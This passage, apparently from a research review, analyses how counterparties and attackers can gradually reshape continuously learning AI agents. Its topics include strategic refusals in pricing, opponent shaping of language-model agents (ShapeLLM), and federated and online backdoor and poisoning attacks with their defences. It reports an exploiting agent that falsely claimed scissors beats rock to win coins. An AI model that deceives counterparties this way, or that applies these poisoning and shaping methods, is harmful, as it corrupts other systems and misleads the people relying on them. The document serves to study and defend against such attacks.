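The arithmetic of moving references applies to any behaviour that a developer can measure, in any kind of system. Part of Kloft and Laskov's result also carries over fairly directly to agents that keep learning. Their fixed-window update moves the centre from c to c + (x − c)/n, which is exactly a gradient step on half the squared distance between c and x, with a constant learning rate of 1/n. Unlimited memory corresponds to a learning rate that keeps shrinking. A live agent would stop learning if its rate shrank towards zero, so the closer match is the fixed window, which lets an attacker make steady progress.

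Extending these results to language models is mostly analogy, because a language model has no single centre or radius. Kloft and Laskov's attacker also knows the detector's exact state and places each point where it most advances the attack. A user with a rating button doesn't know the weights or the gradient, and has to wait for the model to write something worth approving. Real attacks should therefore be less efficient than the formulas imply, though nobody can say by how much.

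Behaviour may also not change in proportion to the data. In Boisvert and colleagues' shop agent, 20 extra poisoned traces took leaks from rare to nearly certain. Even if an attacker adds only a few traces at a time, the agent's behaviour could suddenly jump. That would help the defender, because even a comparison with the last checkpoint can catch a jump, as long as the test includes the right trigger. But the data may also change the model internally before its behaviour changes. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a little bad advice changed the model's internal activity but not its test results, so comparing only its answers with a fixed reference would have raised no alarm.

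It is also unclear whether honest data dilute an attack on a language model as the formula v/(1 − v) implies. The attack in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* fits the formula, but the 250-document experiments don't. The most likely explanation is that dilution works for behaviour that honest users also exhibit or rate, but hardly at all for behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger.

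Knowing how far a live agent's values drift per thousand interactions would help people decide how often to check it, but the evidence for any such figure is very weak. The experiments on persuasion measured changes within a conversation, Hong measured errors in simulated sensors, and neither can be converted into a rate of change in a language model's weights. Interactions are also a poor unit, because Cursor's Tab handles a thousand requests in about a fifth of a second, while a private agent with 20 conversations a day takes seven weeks to reach a thousand. The effect on training depends on how many updates those interactions feed into and what share of each update they make up.

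Developers can't safely extrapolate long-term drift from a short test. Suppose a developer measured drift over a thousand interactions and wanted to predict it over a million. The drift will be a thousand times larger if it all points one way and about 32 times larger if it is random, but it may hardly grow at all if ordinary data strongly counteract it. A short test can't reliably distinguish between these cases.

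Researchers have only begun to build tests for slow manipulation. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions or lie hidden in a model's weights. One person classified all the papers, so the exact counts are uncertain. Since then, Yang and colleagues have released MemoryDojo, which follows an agent's memory through a series of sessions, but its attacker acts only once and the agent's weights don't change. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would apply small, steady pressure to a live agent over hundreds of updates and compare the agent with both its first checkpoint and an unpressured copy.

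## Counterparties that train an agent through negotiation and trade

An agent that buys or sells gets much of its experience from the people it trades with. These counterparties can influence what it learns without a rating button, a planted document or access to the training system. A selling agent earns a profit when a buyer accepts its price and nothing when the buyer refuses. Both outcomes are recorded accurately, so a check for false rewards would remove neither. The next update makes the agent more likely to ask prices that sold and less likely to ask prices that didn't. A buyer who knows this can refuse a good offer to train the agent to ask for less.

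### A buyer who refuses on purpose

Suppose an item costs the seller 40, the seller's agent asks 80, and a buyer values the item at 100. A sale at 80 gains the buyer 20 and the seller 40. The buyer now refuses every price above 55 for ten rounds. If none of those rounds ends in a sale, the buyer gives up 10 × 20 = 200 and the seller loses 10 × 40 = 400. Once the agent has learned to ask 55, the buyer gains an extra 25 per deal and recovers the 200 after eight deals. The seller earns 25 less on each of those deals and on every later one.

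In general, a buyer with value v who pushes the price from p down to p′ by refusing n times recovers the cost after

n · (v − p) / (p − p′)

deals. The tactic is cheapest for buyers who gain little from ordinary deals. A buyer who valued the item at 85 would give up only 50 over the ten rounds and recover it in two deals.

Nobody has measured how many refusals a real agent would need in order to learn. Ten refusals would have little effect in a batch of thousands of records, but a private copy might learn from that few, since OpenClaw-RL picked up a simulated user's preferences in about ten sessions. The seller must also sometimes try a price of 55 or less, because otherwise it learns from the refusals only that higher prices fail.

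Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, studied almost exactly this situation, with a seller who learns prices from one returning buyer. They showed that a standard guarantee for learning algorithms, called "no regret", does not protect the seller. The guarantee is that the algorithm's average regret, measured here as how much worse it does than always taking the best single action, shrinks towards zero. If the buyer refuses every price above 55, the best fixed price in hindsight is 55, so a seller that settles there has almost no regret. The better the algorithm is at reducing regret, the sooner it settles on 55.

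Amin and colleagues therefore compare the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a buyer who accepts any price below their value. They call the difference strategic regret. They prove that, under any pricing algorithm, the worst-case strategic regret grows at least in proportion to

T_γ = γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_T,

where γ_t is the weight the buyer gives to a gain in round t. If the buyer cares about later rounds as much as the present one, the seller's loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

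An impatient buyer can't afford to wait for the lower price. In the example, suppose the buyer values a gain in each round at γ times the same gain one round earlier, and trade continues indefinitely. Ten refusals then pay off only if

20 · (1 − γ¹⁰) < 25 · γ¹⁰,

which requires γ to be above about 0.92.

Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, use this impatience to defend the seller. They say a buyer "lies" by refusing a price below their value. If the seller searches for the right price by repeatedly halving the possible range, a single lie can bring the price below half the buyer's value. They propose that the seller repeat a refused price for several rounds before lowering it. If the seller in the example needed three refusals instead of one to lower the price, the buyer would have to hold out for 30 rounds and give up 600,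 which would be worthwhile only with γ above about 0.97. But honest buyers who can't afford the first price also have to wait longer for a lower one.

A seller may not benefit from learning when the buyer is patient. *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions* (2018) found that a seller who discounts the future at the same rate as the buyer does no better by adjusting prices as it learns than by choosing one price and keeping it.

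### How other buyers or a price floor spoil the tactic

Suppose the same weights serve many buyers, and everyone except the manipulator will pay 80. If the manipulator accounts for a share f of the seller's encounters, asking 80 earns an average of 40(1 − f), while asking 55 always earns 15. The lower price earns more only if f is above 62.5%. An ordinary customer's share is far smaller, so one who refused to pay 80 would keep losing 20 a round and never get the discount.

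This protection fails if the buyer's name appears in the agent's context, because the name can then trigger a separate price. Other buyers are also little help once the agent has settled on 55, because they all accept that price without revealing that they would have paid 80. The agent can find this out only by sometimes asking for more.

Huang, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders*, prove that a seller can safely learn prices if no bidder takes part in more than a small fraction of the rounds, or if bidders discount the future enough. Their algorithm occasionally picks a price at random, so a bidder who understates their value risks missing an item they wanted. It also adds noise to limit the effect of any one bid on later prices. The proof requires that bidders can't see the results of rounds they didn't take part in, so it wouldn't apply to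 a market with public prices.

A price floor can work without other buyers. If a rule outside the agent's weights prevented it from selling below 60, a buyer who insisted on 55 would never get a deal. But a buyer who discovered the floor could demand 60 instead and recover the 200 after ten deals, or after 40 deals if the floor were 75. A higher floor gives more protection, but it also turns away honest customers, such as someone willing to pay 65, who would have given the seller a profit of 25.

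### A seller who gives the goods away first

A learning buyer is vulnerable too. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) asked how much a seller could earn from a buyer who chooses bids with a no-regret algorithm. They cite evidence that most advertisers on the search engine Bing bid much like no-regret learners, which gives the question some practical basis.

Many standard algorithms rarely choose an action whose record is clearly worse than another's. Let σ_i,t be the total reward that action i would have earned over the first t of T rounds. An algorithm is "mean-based" if, whenever

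σ_i,t < σ_j,t − εT

for some other action j, it chooses i with probability at most ε, where ε shrinks towards zero as T grows. Common versions of multiplicative weights, which makes an action exponentially more likely as its total reward grows, fit this description.

In an example from Braverman and colleagues, scaled here to 1,200 rounds, an item is worth 25 to the buyer in half the rounds, 50 in a quarter and 100 in a quarter. A seller who charges one fixed price can earn at most 30,000. Instead, the seller gives the item away free whenever the buyer bids 100 during the first 600 rounds, then charges 100 for it.

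The buyer keeps a separate record for each value. When the item is worth 50, bidding 100 gains 50 a round in the first half and loses 50 in the second. The running total stays above zero until the end, so the buyer keeps overpaying. When the item is worth 25, the total reaches zero at round 800 and the buyer stops. The seller therefore sells in every round from 601 to 800 and in half the rounds after that, for 400 sales at 100 each, or 40,000.

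Braverman and colleagues prove that a more elaborate schedule can earn the seller revenue arbitrarily close to the buyer's entire expected value, here 60,000, from any mean-based learner. The seller doesn't need to know how the buyer's values are distributed. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to auctions with several such buyers.

To extract the full value, the seller needs a buyer who will bid more than the item is worth. If the buyer never overbids, the seller can still earn 35,000 in the example. Bids of 50 win throughout, while bids of 25 win only after the first 400 rounds. By then, bidding 50 has such a good record when the item is worth 100 that the buyer never switches to 25.

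Overpaying like this is understandable, because a learner can't easily tell whether high prices are permanent or a temporary run of bad luck. Braverman and colleagues also describe a no-regret algorithm that solves the problem by comparing its results with what it would have earned by bidding as though the item were worth less. When the item is worth 50, this buyer would find that it had stopped bidding at round 800 in the cases where the item was worth 25, and that stopping had been the better choice. Against this algorithm, the seller can earn at most what the best fixed price would bring, plus an amount that becomes negligible over many rounds.

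### Which learning rules resist

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) extended this work from auctions to any two-player game with a finite set of actions. They call the player who plans ahead the optimizer. The Stackelberg value is what the optimizer would earn per round by publicly committing to a strategy, possibly randomized, and letting the learner choose its best response. Under mild assumptions, an optimizer can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner. It can't do better in the long run if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total, or if the learner has only two actions.

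With three actions, a mean-based learner can do much worse. In Deng and colleagues' example, the optimizer chooses a row, the learner chooses a column, and each cell lists the optimizer's payoff followed by the learner's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, just above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer does best when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if the optimizer commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the optimizer loses 2. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

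Against a mean-based learner, the optimizer plays Top for the first half of the game. The learner soon settles on Left, and Middle builds up a bad record. The optimizer then switches to Bottom. Left quickly falls behind, while Middle needs the whole second half to make up its earlier losses. Right has the best record in the meantime, so the learner plays it almost until the end. The optimizer earns about 2 a round for half the game, an average of about 1 a round over the whole game.

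A learner can resist by asking a more detailed question about its past. Its swap regret is

max over π of Σ_t [ r(π(i_t), t) − r(i_t, t) ],

where i_t is the action it took in round t, r is the reward, and π is any rule for replacing each action with another. In the example, a learner that checked the rounds in which it had played Right would find that Middle would have paid 1 more each time. Deng and colleagues prove that an optimizer can't beat the Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner whose average swap regret shrinks to zero. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the converse. If a learner lacks this property, there is some game in which an optimizer can earn substantially more than the Stackelberg value.

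The best way to steer a learner can be extremely hard to compute, even for someone who knows exactly how the learner works. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove that, for a broad class of mean-based learners, no efficient algorithm can always find a plan that comes within a certain fixed loss per round of the best one, unless P = NP. But this result concerns worst cases, and a counterparty doesn't need the best plan. It can work out a simple one by hand, such as giving away goods and then charging for them.

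None of these theorems covers a language model trained by policy gradient, which may be neither mean-based nor low in swap regret. But its weights accumulate the effects of past updates, so it could plausibly be slow to abandon an action that used to earn high rewards.

### From LOLA to model-free opponent shaping

An agent can learn this kind of steering through opponent shaping. An ordinary "naive" learner treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, an agent that accounts for how its opponent is about to learn.

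Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two players' weights and V₁ and V₂ their expected total rewards. A naive player 1 changes its weights by δ∇₁V₁, where δ is its step size and ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to its own weights. LOLA instead tries to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), with Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂,

where Δθ₂ is the naive step it expects from its opponent and η is the size of that step. To a first approximation, this gives the update

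Δθ₁ = δ · ∇₁V₁ + δη · (∇₂V₁)ᵀ · ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The extra term combines two quantities. ∇₂V₁ measures how player 1's reward would change if its opponent's weights changed, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how player 1's weights affect the direction in which the opponent learns. For the buyer in the earlier example, the first corresponds to how much a lower asking price would benefit the buyer, and the second to how a refusal affects the seller's next update.

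Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better in any one round by defecting, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. Each player scored −1 when both cooperated and −2 when both defected. Two naive learners ended up with about −1.98 each per round, while two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and mostly learned tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

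In a separate test, a LOLA agent earned −1.28 against a naive learner, which earned −1.54. Two naive learners playing each other earned −1.99 each, so shaping a learner doesn't always harm it, although the shaper gained more.

LOLA is limited as an attack because it looks only one update ahead and needs the opponent's weights or an estimate of them. In a more complex coin-collecting game, two LOLA agents made the cooperative choice, picking up coins of their own colour, about 80% of the time with access to each other's weights and about 60% when they had to estimate them. *COLA* (2022) notes that LOLA also assumes its opponent isn't trying to shape it in return.

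*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) removes the need to know the opponent's weights and learning rule. Its method, M-FOS, treats each complete game as one step in a longer "meta-game". The opponent learns between games, and the shaper can learn by trial and error how to steer that learning to increase its own total reward across many games. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses M-FOS as a security case study and reports that, in the prisoner's dilemma, it scored higher against every opponent than it would have through mutual cooperation.

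The strategy a shaper learns depends on its opponents. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), M-FOS commonly learns to exploit naive learners, but two M-FOS agents trained to shape each other learn to reciprocate. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplified M-FOS into a single agent that remembers earlier games, and this version led to the first tests on language models.

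### ShapeLLM

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language-model agent could steer another's training just by playing against it. Both agents in the paper's system, ShapeLLM, used Gemma 2, an open model with 2 billion parameters, and learned by updating a small set of extra weights. They played simple games in which each move was a single token, such as C for cooperate or D for defect.

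Each trial had five games of 20 rounds, played one after another, with five copies running in parallel. The opponent updated its weights after every game, so the shaper saw the effects of five updates per trial. The shaper updated its own weights only at the end of the trial, to increase its total reward. Its prompt contained the last pair of moves and a running count of earlier outcomes, but nothing about the opponent's weights.

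The researchers ran each shaping experiment five times with different random seeds, so the runs differed only by chance. After training, each pair played 100 games. The table gives the average payoff per round.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
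| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator earns 4 and the cooperator earns 0. The shaper earned close to 4 a round, so its opponent had learned to cooperate with an agent that nearly always defected, even though the opponent could have earned at least 1 a round by always defecting. During training, the shaper cut its cooperation sharply, held it steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further.

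In chicken, each player wants the other to swerve, and both lose heavily if neither does. Early in training, the shaper refused to swerve and forced its opponent to do so. When two ordinary learners played each other, one also ended up swerving, but which one varied between runs.

The results for cooperation are just as strong. In the stag hunt, two players who hunt a stag together earn 4 each, but a player who tries it alone earns nothing. Ordinary learners chose the safer option, hunting hare for 1 each, in 90% of runs, while the shaper led its opponent to hunt stag every time. In the last game in the table, the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 without changing the opponent's payoffs. The opponent still had a short-term reason to defect, but it learned to cooperate and nearly tripled its reward. The researchers also considered rewarding the shaper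 for the sum of both players' payoffs, but that made cooperation the shaper's best choice whatever its opponent did, so the opponent was free to defect.

To check whether the shaper succeeded simply because it had more information, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two ordinary learners a count of earlier outcomes in the current game. The count made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. It seemed to help in chicken, but the original labels for the opponent's moves had made the opponent likely to swerve from the start, and the advantage reversed when the researchers changed those labels. The shaper also succeeded against opponents with different starting tendencies in all three competitive games.

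The matching-pennies result suggests that the opponents were unusually weak learners. One player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so choosing at random keeps a player's average loss near zero. Deng and colleagues' result for games with a constant total implies that a no-regret learner would also come close to zero over a long game. The opponent instead lost almost every round. The researchers had cut the opponents' learning rate to a tenth in this game because ordinary learners otherwise settled into fixed patterns. The slower learning may have made it harder for the opponent to stop losing.

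A real counterparty would face other difficulties. The opponent learned only from playing the shaper, which is realistic only for a private copy with a single trading partner. The shaper needed many trials of 500 rounds each, and the researchers adjusted its training settings for different games and opponents. An attacker might be able to practise on a similar model first, but Garcia Segura and colleagues did not test whether a trained shaper could steer a new model. They also did not test larger models or let the agents negotiate in words.

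### Training agents to resist exploitation

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tried to train agents that cooperate without becoming easy to exploit. When models from several families played against themselves under ordinary reinforcement learning, they all became greedy, even if they had started out fairly cooperative.

The researchers adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage, A, is how much better it turns out than the agent's average result in that situation. Ordinary training makes an action more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment uses

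A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) · A₁(k),

where A₂ is the other player's advantage, β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ again gives less weight to distant rounds. The sum measures how well the agent has been doing recently. If it is positive, training favours actions that also help the other player. If it is negative, training favours actions that hurt them. The agent therefore learns to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment, without the costly calculations that make LOLA impractical for language models.

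The most realistic test was a bargaining game called Trust-and-Split. In each round, two agents divide ten coins. Each agent privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the coins are worth 10 each to the agent with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The agents exchange messages and then propose how many coins to keep. They earn the most over time if they are honest and let whoever values the coins more take them all.

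Piche and colleagues compared their agents with greedy ones and with cooperative ones trained to maximise both players' total reward. All the agents were versions of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, trained with eight random seeds.

| Pairing | First agent's reward per round | Second agent's reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Two cooperative agents | 49.9 | 49.9 |
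| Cooperative and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The Advantage Alignment agents lost little to greedy partners and did well with each other. They also took some advantage of the purely cooperative agents, so they were hard to exploit but not entirely fair.

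Piche and colleagues then trained a fresh agent to exploit opponents with fixed weights. The agent began to succeed after about 50 training steps against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with low reasoning effort. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, so it deserved the coins, and the larger model accepted this. When the opponent was an Advantage Alignment agent, the fresh agent found no way to exploit it and learned to cooperate.

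This is good evidence that the method can produce agents that are hard to exploit, but the Advantage Alignment agents had stopped learning, so the experiment couldn't show whether a patient counterparty might gradually train the resistance away. Two of the eight runs still produced greedy agents, and three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, broke down and produced malformed text. Training also requires access to the other players' rewards, which a company could arrange in a simulation but probably not with real customers.

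### Hard bargaining, manipulation and changed values

Refusing a good offer is part of ordinary bargaining. One way to tell whether a counterparty is trying to change an agent's dispositions is to ask whether they would do the same with an agent that never learned. A buyer would still refuse 80 if another supplier charged 70, or if they expected a better offer later in the same negotiation. The buyer in the earlier example would accept 80 from such an agent, because refusing a price that never changes only gives up 20 each time.

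Even then, whether the refusals count as manipulation depends on the seller's consent. Amin and colleagues assume that the seller announces its pricing algorithm in advance, and such a seller would have little reason to complain when buyers took advantage of the algorithm. A buyer's behavior is much easier to call manipulation if the buyer uses several accounts to imitate a whole market, or lies about facts, as the agent did about scissors and rock.

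The method alone doesn't settle the question either. ShapeLLM used the same training procedure in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The opponent's payoff rose from 1.30 to 3.96 in the stag hunt, which its owner would probably welcome, but fell from 1.00 to 0.10 in the prisoner's dilemma, which no owner would agree to.

As with the purchasing agent that favoured one paper supplier, a lower asking price could reflect either a mistake or a change in values. The agent may still be trying to make as much profit as possible but have concluded that buyers won't pay more than 55. Reliable evidence that a buyer would pay 80 should then make it ask for 80 again. Or it may have learned to put closing a deal ahead of profit. It might then give in even when it knows the buyer would pay more, and might also give in on delivery dates.

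Training doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, since both make the agent ask for 55. The learners in the pricing theory have only a record of past rewards, so they can acquire wrong estimates but not new values. ShapeLLM's opponent is harder to classify, because its prompt described the payoffs correctly, yet it kept making a move that cost it money. But the researchers didn't pair it with a new partner after training, so its cooperation may have been a habit specific to that shaper.

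## Comparison with poisoning in federated and online learning

Long before companies trained agents on live use, researchers were studying poisoning in federated and online learning, which also train models continuously. In federated learning, many devices help train one shared model, while in online learning each example changes the model as it arrives. This work includes proofs and large experiments that research on agents still lacks, but some of its most alarming results depend on attackers having powers that an agent's users don't.

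### How one participant can take over an average

Federated learning lets a company train on private data without collecting it. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives Google's phone keyboard and Apple's Siri as examples. In each round, a central server sends the current model to some of the devices, known as clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back an update, the difference between its new weights and the ones it received. The server averages these updates and adds the average to the shared model.

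With 100 clients, all taking part, the new weights are

G′ = G + (u₁ + u₂ + … + u₁₀₀) / 100,

where G is the current weights and each u is one client's update. Suppose one client wants to shift the weights by d. If it submits d, averaging reduces the shift to d/100. If it submits 100d, the division cancels out and the full shift reaches the shared model. Near the end of training, the honest updates mostly cancel one another, so the result is almost exactly the model the attacker wanted.

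The server can prevent this by shrinking any update longer than a limit S down to that length. The attacker then adds at most S/100 to the average, a hundredth of what all the clients could add together. The limit gives less protection when honest clients disagree, as they usually do. If the other 99 updates have length S but point in unrelated directions, together they move the average by only about S/10, so the attacker's push is a tenth as large as theirs combined. By the earlier arithmetic of slow manipulation, a steady push of that size would move the model as far as the honest clients' random updates after about 100 rounds.

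### Backdoors in federated models

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) called the scaling trick "model replacement" and tested it on two tasks. The first was image classification with 100 participants, where the attacker wanted the model to mistake certain cars, such as those with racing stripes, for birds. The second was predicting the next word in Reddit posts, with about 80,000 users as participants. The attacker wanted the model to complete a particular sentence with a chosen word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

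A single attacker who took part in one round, with an update scaled up 100 times, immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing the model's ordinary accuracy. The backdoor then faded as honest training continued, faster if its trigger was a common sentence, but even a fairly poor one worked for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors planted early in training disappeared quickly, but those planted near the end lasted much longer because the honest updates were by then mostly cancelling out. A released agent is closer to the late case, since most of its training is over.

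Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tested attackers who changed only their own training data, not the training software. These attackers achieved nothing in a single round. With repeated rounds, they needed 20% of the participants to do as well on the image task as model replacement did with 1%. On the word task, model replacement needed 8 of the 80,000 participants to reach a 50% success rate. For poisoned data alone, the paper's introduction gives 400 participants, but its results section gives 2.5%, which would be about 2,000. By either figure, attackers who can't edit the update need at least 50 times as many participants on the word task.

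Later work supports both sides of this comparison. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes versions of model replacement that stay within the server's limits on size and variance. But *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers model replacement less realistic than gradual poisoning by several clients. It also notes that a backdoor from only one client may vanish as the model keeps learning.

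### Averages that tolerate bad updates

*GuardFed* (2025) cites a proof that no fixed weighted sum of the updates can tolerate even one malicious client. Researchers have therefore designed rules that treat extreme updates differently from ordinary ones. Suppose four honest clients submit changes of 0, 1, 2 and 4 to one weight, an average of 1.75, and an attacker submits 100. The table shows what each rule would do. The last column gives the accuracy Shejwalkar and colleagues report for an image classifier trained by 1,000 clients with differing data and no attacker.

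| Rule | What the server does | Change to the weight | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Averages every update | 21.4 | 86.6% |
| Size limit | Shrinks updates above a limit, here 4, then averages | 2.2 | 86.6% |
| Median | Takes the middle value for each weight | 2 | 84.2% |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values for each weight, then averages | 2.3 | 86.6% |
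| Krum | Keeps only the update closest to its neighbours | 1 | 46.9% |

Multi-Krum, a variant that averages several of the updates Krum would choose, brings accuracy back up to 86.2%. All the robust rules easily handle an attacker who submits a value of 100, but a value of 4 is harder to handle because an honest client might have submitted it too.

Krum can help an attacker. When honest clients' data differ, their updates are widely scattered, so an attacker who submits an update close to the current model may have the nearest neighbours. In a round with 1,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum was very likely to choose an attacker's update even when only a tiny fraction of participants were attackers. The median discards much of the information in unusual honest clients' updates, and it cut the word model's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% with no attacker present. *GuardFed*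 notes that many robust rules work much less well when clients' data differ, and that newer ones rely on a clean test set held by the server.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tried combining a size limit with random noise. Backdoors still got through when attackers made up 5% of the participants in a round, and settings strict enough to stop them also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. Many federated systems are also harder to defend because they use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that protects clients' privacy by showing the server only the combined update. The server therefore can't inspect or trace individual updates.

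### The dispute over realistic attackers

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that much of this research assumes impossible attackers. Leading attacks assumed that up to 25% of clients could be malicious, which would mean 250 million phones for a keyboard with a billion installations. They consider 0.1% a practical upper limit for attackers who poison data and 0.01% for those who alter updates, because altering updates requires breaking into each device. At their price of about $25 a phone, even 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, not counting the work of breaking in and avoiding detection. They suggest that anyone able to do that could make money more directly by stealing logins.

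With these smaller shares, a plain average mostly withstood attempts to reduce accuracy. Poisoned data from 0.1% of clients lowered the CIFAR-10 image classifier's accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, and altered updates from 0.01% of clients lowered it to 82.9%. The robust rules usually lost less than one percentage point even with 1% of clients malicious, and a simple size limit did as well as the more complicated rules. Capping how much data each client could contribute was also enough to stop data poisoning. For the handwriting task, the paper gives the loss from altered updates as 10 points in its introduction but about 2 in its results section.

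Much of the protection comes from chance. In the handwriting simulation, the server chooses 50 of 34,000 clients each round. An attacker who controls 0.01% of all clients has only three or four, and at least one of these takes part in about one round in 200. But Shejwalkar and colleagues score each attack by the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round, so damage after that peak doesn't count. That makes sense if the company can recognise and keep the best version. A continuously updated agent, however, has to work properly in every version users receive.

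Critics of this reassuring view argue that an attacker doesn't need to break into phones. *MPAF* (2022) proposes adding fake clients instead, which costs much less. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found that updates in older attacks changed direction between rounds, so much of their effect cancelled out. In their attack, fake clients push the model in the same randomly chosen direction throughout. These clients receive the shared model each time they take part, so the attacker can check whether the model is moving that way and submit smaller updates if it isn't.

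With 240 fake clients and 1,200 real ones, this attack raised the error rate by between 16 and 91 percentage points across five datasets, tested against eight defences and plain averaging. In 29 of the 45 combinations of dataset and method, the resulting model was little better than guessing, or worse. The researchers then tried to detect fake clients by the unusually consistent direction of their updates, but slight variations in the attack defeated this defence too.

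The two sides disagree mainly about identity checks. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the company already keeps out fake accounts, while Xie and colleagues assume that an attacker can create them with software that imitates phones. Reaching the same ratio of fake clients on the billion-phone keyboard would take 200 million imitation phones, which seems far-fetched, but a small service might not notice a few hundred. Both papers study attacks that try to ruin a model's accuracy, whereas someone who wants to change an agent's values needs the agent to keep working. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that mislabelled data can plant a backdoor despite the best defences, even where the same method fails to reduce overall accuracy.

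### Online learning and the attacker's timing

A spam filter that adjusts itself after every message is an online learner. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, analysed a simple kind, logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of an example by a weight and adds up the results. After each example, the weights θ become

θ′ = θ + η · yx / (1 + exp(y · (θ · x))),

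where x is the list of features, y is the label (+1 or −1) and η is the learning rate. Every example therefore moves the weights in the direction of yx, further if the model got it wrong than if it was already right.

Wang and colleagues compare two attackers, both of whom know the model's weights and the filter that screens incoming examples. The "semi-online" attacker knows all the honest examples in advance, can insert poisoned ones anywhere among them, and cares only about the final model. The "fully-online" attacker sees only the examples that have already arrived, can insert poisoned ones only at set times, and wants the model to make as many mistakes as possible along the way. Someone trying to manipulate an agent can't see future examples either, and usually doesn't know the weights, but often wants a lasting change, as the semi-online attacker does.

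A filter that rejects very large examples hardly hinders the semi-online attacker. It limits the length of x but not its direction, so the attacker can keep submitting examples that point from the current weights towards the target. The number of examples needed grows only logarithmically with the precision required. If each example halved the remaining distance, ten would reduce it about a thousandfold and twenty about a millionfold. A stricter limit slows the attack but also rejects honest examples.

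Checking labels can be much more effective. Suppose the attacker supplies only x, and a person or program assigns the correct y. The total change in the weights is then

θ_final − θ_start = c₁y₁x₁ + c₂y₂x₂ + …,

where every c is positive. If all the correctly labelled examples lie in a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, then this sum always points towards somewhere in that region. A target that lies in any other direction is unreachable, however many examples the attacker adds. For instance, if a certain feature is positive in every spam message and negative in every legitimate one, each correctly labelled message raises its weight. Nobody can then use correctly labelled messages to lower it.

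By the same theorem, the check fails if correctly labelled examples of every small size exist in the direction of the target, because the attacker can choose those and get there quickly. This resembles the attack on agent memory that used true but unusual cases. Wang and colleagues proved this result but didn't test it experimentally, because they had no suitable labelling method for their datasets.

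### Why easy problems are harder to poison

Whether an attack succeeds also depends on how quickly honest examples repair the damage. Wang and colleagues give two extreme cases, each with a size filter and one poisoned example for every ten honest ones. In the easy case, the only feature is always 1 or −1, and its sign gives the label. The learner can get the whole rule from any honest example, and the attacker can't cause mistakes on more than 10% of the honest examples.

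The hard problem has 10,000 features, and each honest example involves only one. Honest data therefore correct each weight about once in 10,000 examples, while one poisoned example can push every weight slightly the wrong way. On this problem, an attacker can almost certainly make the model get at least half of the first million honest examples wrong.

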